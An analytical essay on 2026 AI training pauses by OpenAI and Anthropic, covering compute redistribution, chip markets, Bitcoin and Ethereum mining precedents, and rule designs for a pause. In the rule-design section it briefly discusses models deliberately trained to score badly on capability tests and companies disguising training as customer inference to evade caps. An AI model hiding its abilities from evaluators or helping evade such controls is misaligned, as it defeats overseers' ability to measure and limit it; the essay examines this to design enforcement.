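The pause may have freed much less computing capacity. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and computing on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning, as part of its normal cycle. If Anthropic had already planned to use the same chips for post-training in those weeks, the pause freed no capacity to move to other work.

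Another reader replied that somebody at Anthropic would probably expose the company if it used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. That is a reason to think the delay is genuine, but it doesn't show how Anthropic is using its chips. The company could sincerely postpone pretraining and still use every chip for post-training, other research or serving customers, all of which its announcement allows.

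According to the same discussion, Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. This is weak evidence about how Anthropic uses its chips, because researchers who change teams may use more or less computing than before, and their old teams may run larger experiments with the computing they leave behind.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait restricts one use of inference, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so it would free few chips unless they had planned to use much more computing with the new model.

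In November, SpaceX was reportedly looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s. The timing is consistent with Anthropic giving up chips because of the delay, but nobody has shown a connection, and Anthropic had good reason to drop expensive short-term computing even without a pause.

Anthropic was unlikely to rent out the chips meant for pretraining during its six-week pause, because a tenant would have had little time to use them. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses left even less time. None of the three pauses is known to have put chips on the rental market, but because they were so short, this is weak evidence that a longer pause wouldn't.

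### How much the market could have noticed

Even if OpenAI had offered all the chips from its largest run to outsiders, the effect on the market would have been hard to see. By Epoch AI's count for Colossus 1, a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A run on 100,000 B200s would therefore use 250,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1.6% of the 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled that year, growing by an average of about 2% a week. At that rate, releasing the whole cluster would have added only as much capacity to the market as a few days of normal growth.

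A coordinated pause that freed 4 million H100e would be 16 times as large. When only one company pauses, its rivals can also rent any chips it gives up.

The announcement dates make any effect even harder to find. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it was over, and didn't say until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, after it had begun. An investor relying on public statements might have thought OpenAI's September pause lasted a month, while a cloud company renting chips to OpenAI could have known the real dates.

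### Rents around the pauses

In June, before any of these pauses, the price of renting some kinds of computing was falling and chip stocks were dropping from record highs, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026). If OpenAI's first pause had come a month earlier, people could easily have mistaken it for the cause of both declines.

Rental prices do not suggest that paused chips flooded the market. An H100 rented for close to $3 an hour in August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and for $2.74 in mid-October, after the September pause. If many paused chips had been offered for rent, prices would probably have been low in August and recovered by October. The two prices come from different indexes, so the fall between them may not be real.

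The November fall in rents overlaps with Anthropic's delay. But rents had started falling in October, and the spare capacity at Asian data centres and startups could also explain the fall.

Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so most of the market couldn't have been reacting to the news before then. The delay could have lowered rents earlier only if Anthropic had released chips or rented fewer new ones. The H200s at SpaceX may be an example, but they would be a small part of the supply.

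### Chipmakers' shares and sales

In mid-September, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the shares of large chipmakers, fell 6% in five days amid talk of a slowdown. OpenAI's largest run had already restarted by then and its second pause hadn't begun, so investors were reacting mainly to what might happen, such as the slower pace Amodei had just called for.

The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown* calls the fall in share prices understandable but argues that AI companies will still need all the data centres they are planning, and more. It cites Bank of America analysts, who noted that the very high price of memory, a key indicator of demand for AI data centres, hadn't changed. Memory prices are better evidence about current orders than share prices, but memory was scarce, so its price might not fall until many buyers had dropped out.

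Later share prices are even harder to interpret, because some moved for reasons that had little to do with frontier training. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* reports that chip companies lost $1 trillion of market value in a single day in late October because of trouble at Intel and in the personal computer market. Around the time of Anthropic's announcement, an agreement to supply processors for Waymo's self-driving cars lifted AMD's shares.

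Nvidia's sales showed no sign of weakness. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which included most of the hold on OpenAI's largest run and all of the September pause. But customers order chips long before Nvidia delivers them, and a cloud company wouldn't refuse a delivery because a tenant had stopped training for two weeks.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are more useful because they depend on what the company expects to sell later. They rose about 40% during the same quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion, so Nvidia evidently didn't expect the pauses to reduce demand much over the next year or two. It had little reason to, since OpenAI had already said in August that it meant to continue, and Anthropic hadn't yet announced anything.

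OpenAI's plans also kept growing. Its newsletter about the August pause, *Pacing our model development*, also announced that the company had joined a project in southern Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, more than four times the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. A few weeks without some of its training didn't make the company give up a large expansion. But the parties must have been negotiating the project long before July, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would make the same decision during a long pause.

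An analyst at the research firm Counterpoint expected any effects to appear only after about six months. That would be late January 2027 for OpenAI's first pause and late March for the September pause. If the analyst is right, the results chipmakers published in autumn 2026 came too early to show any effect.

### Lenders became more cautious

The warning signs were stronger in credit markets than in sales. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a company instead of to a very safe borrower such as the US government. In the three months before early December, CoreWeave's spread rose by 5.57 percentage points and Oracle's by 1.78, according to Világgazdaság. On $1 billion of new debt, these increases would add about $56 million a year to CoreWeave's interest and about $18 million to Oracle's.

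Both companies build computing capacity for frontier developers, and the three months include OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay. Lenders may have begun to worry that a longer pause would leave such companies with debts and no tenants. But a short pause would hardly affect income from take-or-pay contracts, and lenders would care much more about whether customers could keep paying for years.

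Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI could spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts. Oracle has also signed leases that last much longer than its contract with OpenAI, so Oracle's lenders had reason to be nervous even if OpenAI never paused training again.

Borrowing had also become harder across the industry. Companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The largest cloud companies accounted for $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times what they had issued in all of 2025. High yields on US government bonds made new debt more expensive. Investors were distinguishing more sharply between companies with steady cash flow and those that depended on outside money, which may explain why CoreWeave's spread rose three times as much as Oracle's.

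A slowdown in training could benefit AI developers but hurt the companies that rent computing to them. Világgazdaság suggests that it might please Anthropic's shareholders, because the company could spend less on training and earn more from its existing models. But the companies that had borrowed to build computing capacity would lose whatever Anthropic saved by renting less of it.

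## Earlier cases in which a large user of computing withdrew

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and involved one company at a time, so they show little about what happens when a large part of an industry's computing capacity loses its workload. Three earlier withdrawals were bigger. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the Ethereum network stopped using mining in 2022, and Microsoft gave up about 2 gigawatts of planned data centres in late 2024 and early 2025.

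### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers. A correct guess lets the miner add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earn new coins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were producing 160 EH/s and drawing about 13 gigawatts.

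The Chinese government announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining on 21 May 2021. Within four weeks, the four provinces with about 90% of China's mining had all issued orders against it, and some were cutting off miners' power (George, Han and Salvo, 2026, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*).

The size of the fall depends on the dates compared. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that the network's hashrate fell 38% in June. De Vries and colleagues measure a 45% fall between May and the beginning of July. The lowest daily figure, 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, was 64% below the May level. But daily figures partly reflect luck, because observers can't count the guesses and have to estimate their number from how often one is correct.

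The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of the network at about 44% in April. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) puts it at 51%, based on the network's total hashrate. Both figures are close enough to the fall to suggest that nearly all Chinese miners stopped at about the same time.

The hashrate had almost recovered by 21 December, about six months after the low, and reached a record in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). If it recovered at a steady pace, the network lost about as much work as it would have if every Chinese machine had been idle for three months. The actual loss was probably larger, because the network would presumably have kept growing without the ban.

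The centre's figures also show where mining went.

| Country | Share of the network, April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 44% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

These are shares of a total that first shrank and then grew. US mining rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, but it had already been growing quickly before China's ban, so only part of the increase came from machines moved from China.

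The August figure of zero for mining in China is probably wrong. Reported mining there jumped to 30 EH/s in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites for that in a month. It thinks many had kept running and disguised their location by routing their connections through other countries. Some of the machines that seemed to have moved abroad may have stayed in China.

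Other machines certainly left China. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks loaded with processors crossing the border from China. George and colleagues find in trade data that Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose 30% relative to exports of similar products, mostly because of sales to the United States. US imports of mining machines rose 58% on a similar comparison, and the increase peaked several months after the ban.

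The same study estimates that the ban cut electricity use by 1,692 gigawatt-hours a month in each of the four Chinese provinces and raised it by 419 in each of five US mining states. The American increase therefore offset only 31% of the Chinese reduction. This can be consistent with a full recovery of the hashrate, because the estimate leaves out Kazakhstan and every other country, and newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. The study also tries to compare electricity use with what it would have been without the ban, and a network can return to its old size while remaining smaller than it would otherwise have become. Bitcoin's total power demand eventually passed its old level, reaching 15.4 gigawatts in March 2023 according to Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023).

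Mining recovered because Bitcoin kept paying for it. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that the network pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. When 45% of the computing disappears, each remaining machine can expect about 1.8 times as many coins as before (1 ÷ 0.55). This gives miners a strong reason to plug in more machines wherever mining is still allowed, and the machines are easy to move, often in the shipping containers they run in.

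This argument assumes that the ban doesn't permanently lower the price of Bitcoin. In fact the price reached a record of about $64,100 that October (Tom's Hardware, *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023*, 2023), which gave miners another reason to expand. However, power for the machines wasn't always available. Kazakhstan had repeated outages towards the end of the year, and miners there had to suspend work.

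### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining on 15 September 2022 in a software change known as the Merge. Since then, the network has chosen who adds each block mainly by how much of its currency each participant has put up as collateral, so participants no longer earn anything by supplying computing power. The Merge made a wider range of machines redundant than China's ban did, because Ethereum miners had mostly used ordinary gaming GPUs.

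A week earlier, Ethereum's hashrate was 874 trillion guesses a second (TH/s), according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023). Based on the performance figures in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022), that would take about 6.6 million Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti cards. The actual number of cards was probably higher because many miners had slower ones, although some miners used specialised machines instead.

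Ethereum miners had known for years that the Merge would end mining on the network, but most kept mining until it happened. Just before the Merge, Ethereum's hashrate was only 18.6% below the record it had set a few months earlier.

Many miners then switched to smaller cryptocurrencies that GPUs could also mine. Kiffer and colleagues convert the hashrates of these coins into Ethereum's units and find that at least 41% of Ethereum's computing power moved to them at the peak. More than five months later, at least 12% was still there. The research firm K33 had relayed a forecast that other coins could take only about 15%. That was far too low for the first day but about right by the following spring.

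Many of the miners who joined the first day's surge lost money. The mining company f2pool (2022) reported that the hashrate of Ergo, a coin mined with GPUs, rose sevenfold in 24 hours, and that no GPU could mine it at a profit. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) included an estimate that 20% to 30% of miners had shut down altogether.

George and colleagues estimate the share that moved at about 30%, which they call a rough approximation. They add up hashrates for different coins without converting them, and they include Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine mainly with specialised machines. Kiffer and colleagues' figures are probably more reliable.

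Mining other coins didn't pay enough to keep the GPUs running. Ethereum's miners had earned about $22.1 million a day, while miners of Ethereum Classic, the largest destination, earned about $0.5 million, according to De Vries. Like Bitcoin, these coins pay out a fixed amount, so each new miner reduced the others' share. Five months later, a given amount of computing earned 87.7% less than it had on Ethereum.

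If RTX 3090 Ti cards had done all of Ethereum's mining, they would have drawn 2.23 gigawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have cost miners about 24% of their income. After an 87.7% fall in income, only miners who paid about 5 cents or less per kilowatt-hour would have covered their electricity costs. Kiffer and colleagues found that some miners who continued were speculating that prices would rise, using the heat from their machines, or mining out of conviction.

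Nobody tracked most of the other GPUs. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved theirs to AI and scientific computing, and both reported heavy losses. Some small owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces, and many others sold them.

Used graphics card prices had already fallen sharply before mining ended. An RTX 3090 sold for an average of $2,704 on eBay in early October 2021 and $957 in August 2022, a fall of 65%. TechSpot's *Used graphics card prices fall up to 50%* links the earlier decline to miners selling their cards as cryptocurrency prices slumped. Supply shortages had also inflated the 2021 prices.

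The Merge itself had a smaller effect. RTX 3090s sold for an average of $897 in the two weeks before it, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, and $834 for all of September. Based on the number of cards sold, the average for the second half of the month was about $808, 10% less than in the first half. Sales also rose from about 23 cards a day to about 50, which suggests that miners were selling off their cards. But Nvidia announced its next generation of cards within days of the Merge, and Tom's Hardware gave both events as possible explanations for the falling prices.

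Ethereum's electricity use fell almost to nothing after the Merge, but nobody knows how much power that saved. De Vries puts the power used by Ethereum mining before the Merge at 0.4 to 9.2 gigawatts. The upper figure is roughly the most that miners could have afforded at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. George and colleagues estimate that US demand alone fell by 6.8 to 16.6 gigawatts. The top of that range is far more than miners worldwide probably used, so something else probably reduced US demand in the same weeks.

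New users may have taken over the Ethereum miners' buildings faster than their GPUs. De Vries cites reports that 250,000 to 500,000 new Bitcoin machines were unused for lack of space, and that Bitcoin miners moved into sites that Ethereum miners had left.

### Microsoft's data-centre leases

In the third case, Microsoft withdrew before anyone had installed chips. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled US data-centre leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts". Microsoft had blamed delays to power and facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025), but the analysts weren't sure of the real reason and suspected that it had ordered too much capacity. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* reports that Microsoft had also become slower to turn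 preliminary agreements into leases.

A month later, the total was much larger. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Reuters, 2025) reports that TD Cowen said on 26 March that Microsoft had withdrawn, within six months, from projects in the US and Europe that would have used 2 gigawatts. That is slightly more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the projects were deferred, so Microsoft could still have returned to them.

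Microsoft didn't confirm the figure. It said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would keep growing strongly in all regions. It also said its plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that financial year was on track. Telecom Review Americas reports that the company expected to spend less on new construction and more on filling data centres with servers.

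TD Cowen's enquiries among suppliers suggested that other large companies quickly took over capacity. Reuters reports that Google did so outside the US and Meta inside the US, but the trade publication DCD, describing the same note, says both did so in Europe. Neither account gives an amount, so it is unclear how much of the 2 gigawatts was leased again.

The analysts thought that Microsoft had more capacity than its current demand forecast required, mainly because it had decided not to support additional training for OpenAI. Unlike in a training pause, OpenAI continued training with other suppliers, including Oracle. The demand that had justified Microsoft's leases still existed, and another company would need buildings to serve it.

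Total computing use almost certainly didn't fall as a result, since the world's operating AI capacity tripled that year. By October, Microsoft had gone from a surplus to worrying about a shortage of powered buildings. Keeping the leases might not have helped, because some of the sites would have taken longer than seven months to open.

### How far the cases carry over to AI training

| Case | Did total use fall? | For how long? | What decided it? | Closest counterpart in AI |
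| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's ban | Yes, by about 40% to 45% | About six months | The same work still paid abroad | A ban on training in one country |
| The Merge | Yes, by most of Ethereum's computing | At least five months, probably for good | Other coins paid too little | A worldwide halt to training |
| Microsoft's leases | Probably not | Does not apply | Other companies wanted the sites | Orders cancelled during a long pause |

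In the two mining cases, the less flexible hardware was put back to use more easily. Bitcoin mining recovered within months even though its machines can do only that job, while most of Ethereum's GPUs, which can do many jobs, left mining altogether. The outcome depended on whether anybody would pay for the work the machines could do. In September 2022, the AI boom had not yet created much demand for spare GPUs, and gaming cards are in any case a poor substitute for data-centre accelerators.

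The amount of other work available also made a great difference. By Kiffer and colleagues' conversion rates, the three main existing coins that took in GPUs (Ethereum Classic, Ergo and Ravencoin) had about 66 TH/s between them before the Merge, while Ethereum had 874 TH/s, 13 times as much. In the earlier example of a coordinated AI pause, the freed chips amount to only a third of the computing that other users already have. The coins' payouts are fixed, so their demand for computing has an elasticity of 1. At that elasticity, adding a third to the existing computing would lower rents by only 25%. Adding 13 times the existing computing would lower earnings by 93%, which few miners could survive.

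After China banned mining, miners in other countries immediately earned more for the same work. If only American developers stopped training, developers elsewhere might likewise gain customers and have more reason to train, though they would have to compete for those customers. A rule that covered every country would leave nowhere to continue the same work, as when Ethereum ended mining, but existing AI models would still have paying users.

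AI chips are also harder to move than mining machines because, as George and colleagues point out, AI data centres have more fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling and fibre connections. They add that companies can send AI work between sites over the network. Chinese miners had to move their machines because they lost their power supply, but a developer that stops training keeps its building and electricity, so finding other work for the chips shouldn't take six months if the demand is there.

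However, the ban and the Merge were both meant to be permanent. Ethereum miners had no reason to keep their machines ready for a return, so they could sell them, whereas a developer in a six-week pause would want its cluster back. The mining cases are therefore better evidence about where chips might go during a long pause than about whether a developer would let them go during a short one.

Microsoft's withdrawal is even weaker evidence about idle chips, because an unused lease costs far less than an unused cluster and another company can change the plans before the building opens. It is more useful as evidence about orders. A large buyer can withdraw from 2 gigawatts of planned capacity within six months without reducing construction across the industry, if its competitors are still expanding. That condition might not hold in a coordinated pause, because Google and Meta might be withdrawing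 too.

All three cases support the modest conclusion that spare capacity goes back to work where somebody will pay enough to run it. They differ in how a large user's departure affected that payment. China's ban raised the earnings of the miners who remained, while the Merge cut them by almost nine tenths. A coordinated pause would lower rents, as the Merge lowered mining income, but from the start there would be far more paid work outside the halted activity than Ethereum's miners ever had.

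## How the terms of a pause decide who gets the capacity

Paid work keeps chips running only if the terms of the pause allow it. A limit on all AI computing, for example, can leave chips switched off while customers wait for them.

The table shows what a hypothetical participating company with 1 million H100e could do under five kinds of rule. The company uses 60% of its capacity for training, with 400,000 H100e on its next frontier model and 200,000 on smaller models. Another 100,000 run experiments and the AI tools its staff use, and 300,000 serve customers.

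| Rule | Capacity freed | Serve customers? | Run experiments? | Lease to another participant? | Lease to a developer outside the pause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training above a capability level | 400,000 | Yes | Yes, below the level | Yes | Yes |
| At most 5% of computing for improving models | 650,000 | Yes | Within the 5%, or as published safety research | Yes, but the tenant has its own cap | Yes |
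| A wait before a new model may help build the next | 0 to 50,000 | Yes | Yes, without the new model's help | Yes | Yes |
| At most half of all chips running | 500,000 | Within the cap | Within the cap | Only if the chips stay within the cap | Only if the chips stay within the cap |
| Registration or consolidation of chips | None, except during a move | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the record | Yes, if the tenant accepts monitoring |

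The entries on leasing assume that the rule restricts participants' own work and doesn't mention leases. Any of the five designs could also forbid leases to outsiders.

### No training above a capability level

In essays published on 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both suggested rules that could halt a particular training run. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that neither company proposed stopping AI development in these essays.

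Amodei's essay outlines five principles for a US law, and the fifth concerns the pace of development. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the law could either limit the computing that companies spend on making models more capable or forbid them to train and release models above a certain capability level without adequate safety measures. Amodei prefers the capability limit and would let a government agency choose the levels. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the agency could block training as well as release.

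OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models crossed each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still supervise what the models do.

In the example, such a rule would halt the training run for the next frontier model, which uses 400,000 H100e. The halt would have no fixed end date, because the run could resume as soon as the company met the safety standard. The company would therefore have little reason to lease the chips out for a year. It would probably keep them and use many for the safety work that could get the run approved.

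Participants might also pass the test at different times. A company that had not yet passed could lease its 400,000 H100e to one that had, which could add them to its own frontier run. That would reward the safer company, but frontier training as a whole would slow much less than one would expect from the number of halted runs.

Much depends on how the agency measures capability. OpenAI proposes using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

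OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. A company could use chips freed by a pause to let an existing model reason for longer, which would make it better at hard problems without changing its perplexity.

The AI Futures Project suggests a combined index of many tests instead, with some kept private so that companies can't prepare for them. A company might still deliberately train its models to score badly. The group thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should reveal any hidden abilities.

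### A cap on computing used to improve models

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed shares, the participant in the example would have 700,000 H100e for outside customers, 250,000 for published safety research and 50,000 for making its models more capable. The participant now uses 300,000 to serve customers, so it would need enough new business to fill another 400,000.

The company might find customers for only, say, 500,000 H100e of computing at any price worth charging. If the 70% minimum applies to the chips it uses, it can run about 714,000 in total and has to leave the other 286,000 idle or give them up. If the minimum applies to all the chips it holds, including idle ones, it has to get rid of 286,000 to comply. The choice of definition could therefore decide whether those chips sit idle or go to someone else.

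A rule of this kind also favours developers with many customers. A developer with few, such as xAI in early 2026, would have to lease out its chips or switch them off, and a rival with more customers would be an obvious candidate to lease them. A sensible rule would count what the rival does with the chips. Otherwise xAI could describe the lease as serving an outside customer, even if the rival used the chips for training.

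Companies could also disguise training work as serving customers. The AI Futures Project warns that an outside company could run a participant's model to produce training data, or to make and score reinforcement learning attempts, and send the results back. All of this would formally count as inference for a customer. The group proposes banning participants from buying AI-generated data and from training on any data they retain from serving customers.

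A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as a company grows. If the participant's fleet quadrupled every year, 5% would come to 200,000 H100e after one year and 800,000 after two, more than the company used for training before the pause. The group proposes that the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the shares in response, which would deal with this problem if the measurements were good enough.

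### A wait before a new model may help build the next

Amodei's fourth principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The agency in charge could extend the legally required wait, and safety work would have narrow exemptions, UA.News reports. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier.

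None of these rules would free many chips, because researchers could switch to the previous model, as they could during Anthropic's 14-day wait. Suppose the participant's researchers would have used 50,000 H100e to run the new model. Even if they stopped using AI altogether, a 90-day wait would free 108 million H100e-hours. Halting the company's frontier run for the same 90 days would free 864 million.

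A waiting period could still slow research considerably, because it affects the quality of the help researchers get from AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. Any such slowdown would not show up in the number of idle chips.

The participant could sell access to its new model immediately, so during the wait of two or three months its customers could use the model in their own AI research while the participant could not. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in the public getting a model before its developer uses it for research, because this gives society more time to respond. But if the law covers only companies at or near the frontier, a smaller developer could use those months to catch up.

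### A cap on all AI computing

A limit on total computing is the surest way to leave chips idle, but it doesn't necessarily stop training. If the participant could run only 500,000 H100e, it might keep serving customers with 300,000 and continue its frontier run on the other 200,000. It would shut down whatever it valued least, which might be safety research. The limit would halt the run only if it were below what customers and other essential work need, or if it came with a separate rule on training.

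The AI Futures Project describes the strictest version in its discussion of international agreements. The group thinks that if governments had to stop development quickly and had made no preparations for checking each other, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a while. If the participant had to switch off 80% of its GPUs, it would have 200,000 left. Even if it used all of those to serve customers, it would have a third less computing for them than before the pause.

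The effect of leasing depends on whether the cap applies to chips or to companies. A cap on chips still applies when they are leased, so leasing doesn't get around it. A cap on each participant's own use would let the company lease its 500,000 surplus H100e to a developer outside the pause, and the world would be using as many chips as before.

The group also lists "proof-of-work" as an alternative to leaving chips idle. The chips would perform useless but easily checked calculations, presumably so that an inspector could confirm they had no time left for anything else. They would look fully used in a count of accelerator-hours and run up a full electricity bill, so an accurate measure of the absorbed share would have to exclude them.

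### Registration and consolidation

Registration records who owns each chip and where it is. Consolidation moves chips to sites that inspectors can watch. Neither frees computing capacity, but each makes the other rules easier to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now, combined several of these measures in a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and move all but small clusters to monitored sites, while letting people keep using existing AI.

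Moving chips could keep them out of use for a long time. If the participant's fleet consisted of one million H100s in 125,000 servers, ten crews that each removed 200 servers a day would need about two months just to take them out. Inspectors could avoid most of this lost time by monitoring large data centres where they are and asking only the owners of small, scattered clusters to move their chips.

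Governments could also refit data centres so that they can run only inference, as the AI Futures Project proposes. One method would be to slow the links between groups of chips, since large training runs rely on those links much more than inference does. The chips could then serve customers throughout the pause, but the developer couldn't quickly return them to training.

This would also reduce the compute overhang. The same group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to limit the overhang if an agreement between countries fell apart.

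### Whether cheap computing helps outsiders

Critics of the rules that keep chips running argue that the capacity would leak to developers outside the pause. In the earlier example, a coordinated pause freed 4 million H100e, and rents fell to 56% of their old level at a demand elasticity of 0.5. A training run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would then cost about $330 million instead of $590 million. The lower rent alone would let an outside developer rent 1.8 times as much computing on the original budget.

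Having 1.8 times as much computing would be a real but limited advantage, equal to four or five months of growth in the largest training runs. The outsider would get this gain once, and rents would rise again as chip orders fell or other users took up the capacity.

Outsiders could still gain capacity indirectly under a ban on leasing to them. Suppose the participant uses its 400,000 freed H100e to serve customers it has won from another cloud company. That company now has spare chips, which it can rent to anybody. The ban covers only the participant's chips, but outsiders can use other chips, which the pause has made cheaper. Only switching chips off or building fewer of them avoids this.

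Some people think leakage is a minor problem because outsiders lack the models and the staff. The AI Futures Project, which gives the most specific estimate, puts Chinese developers about four to eight months behind American ones in raw capability, but thinks much of their progress comes from copying the abilities of American models and using methods Americans discovered. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

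By that estimate, leakage hardly matters in a six-week pause but could undo a US-only pause of more than a year. A pause that moves chips to inference could also help outsiders catch up sooner, because copying a model's abilities means running it many times, and the added inference capacity makes that cheaper. Copying only brings outsiders to the level of the paused models, though, and they would need their own discoveries to go further.

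The shortage of staff may not last either. Researchers who want to train frontier models could leave a paused company for one that is still training, and they would take much of their knowledge with them. An outsider that had hired these researchers would get more use out of the freed chips.

Anthropic made a broader version of the leakage argument in June, saying that if one laboratory paused alone, the main result would be a change in who leads the field. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic believes a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others.

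Amodei would restrict the supply of chips to countries that don't join the pause. He wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. To keep computing capacity from reaching countries outside the pause, the limits would have to cover renting chips as well as buying them, because a developer abroad can use an American data centre remotely.

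### Whether more inference can replace training

The other objection to redistribution is that inference can make AI more capable even if nobody trains a new model. The simplest way is to let a model try a problem many times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent and something can recognise a correct answer, then:

chance of solving the problem in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

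A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts would have a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 44. Repeated attempts work well for computer programs that pass or fail a test, but badly when nobody can tell which answer is right. They don't help with problems the model can never solve.

The chips freed by a pause make intensive reasoning available to more people, but they barely change the hardest problem that a determined developer can solve. In the example, moving 400,000 H100e to inference gives the participant 2.3 times as much inference computing. Spread evenly over every task, that would raise a 10% success rate to about 22%. But even before the pause, the participant could have given one important problem a thousand times the usual computing by taking a small part of its fleet away from customers.

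AI research is the more worrying use. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees in March, and the median respondent estimated that AI assistance let them produce about four times as much, Quartz reports. METR's estimate is much smaller, with models improving nearly twice as fast, but it measures the pace of model improvement rather than employees' output. People also often overrate their own productivity. Research needs large experiments as well as code, so faster programming alone wouldn't speed up model improvement by the same factor.

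If a pause halted training but let the participant use its 400,000 freed H100e to run AI agents doing research, the agents could prepare code, data and plans for the next run. The participant's models wouldn't improve until training resumed, but they would then improve faster than if the chips had served customers. This is a good reason to combine a halt on training with a limit on AI-assisted research. Without that limit, much of the work that the pause was meant to slow could continue as inference.

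### What redistribution pays for

Supporters of redistribution say that serving customers makes a pause affordable. The 400,000 H100e would cost about $2.4 billion to rent for 90 days at October's H100 rate. If each dollar of that computing brought in 68 cents, the earlier cautious guess based on Anthropic's accounts, the participant would recover about $1.6 billion. It would probably recover less in a coordinated pause, because its competitors would be looking for customers too. Even half of the $1.6 billion would make the company considerably more willing to join, and to stay in if the pause lasted longer than it expected.

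The claim that freed chips could do safety research is harder to assess. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work and is moving more than 100 others. If the participant in the example had 500 safety researchers, its 25% share would come to 500 H100e per researcher. Some experiments need far more than that, but 500 people probably would not have enough good experiments ready on the first day to use all that capacity.

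The AI Futures Project suggests starting with about 5%, or 50,000 H100e here, and raising the share once the work produces results. It also proposes letting companies donate the computing capacity to outside safety organisations, which would bring in more researchers.

Safety research can also make models more capable, and an auditor may not be able to tell which of the two a company is aiming for. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then be funding research that all its competitors could use.

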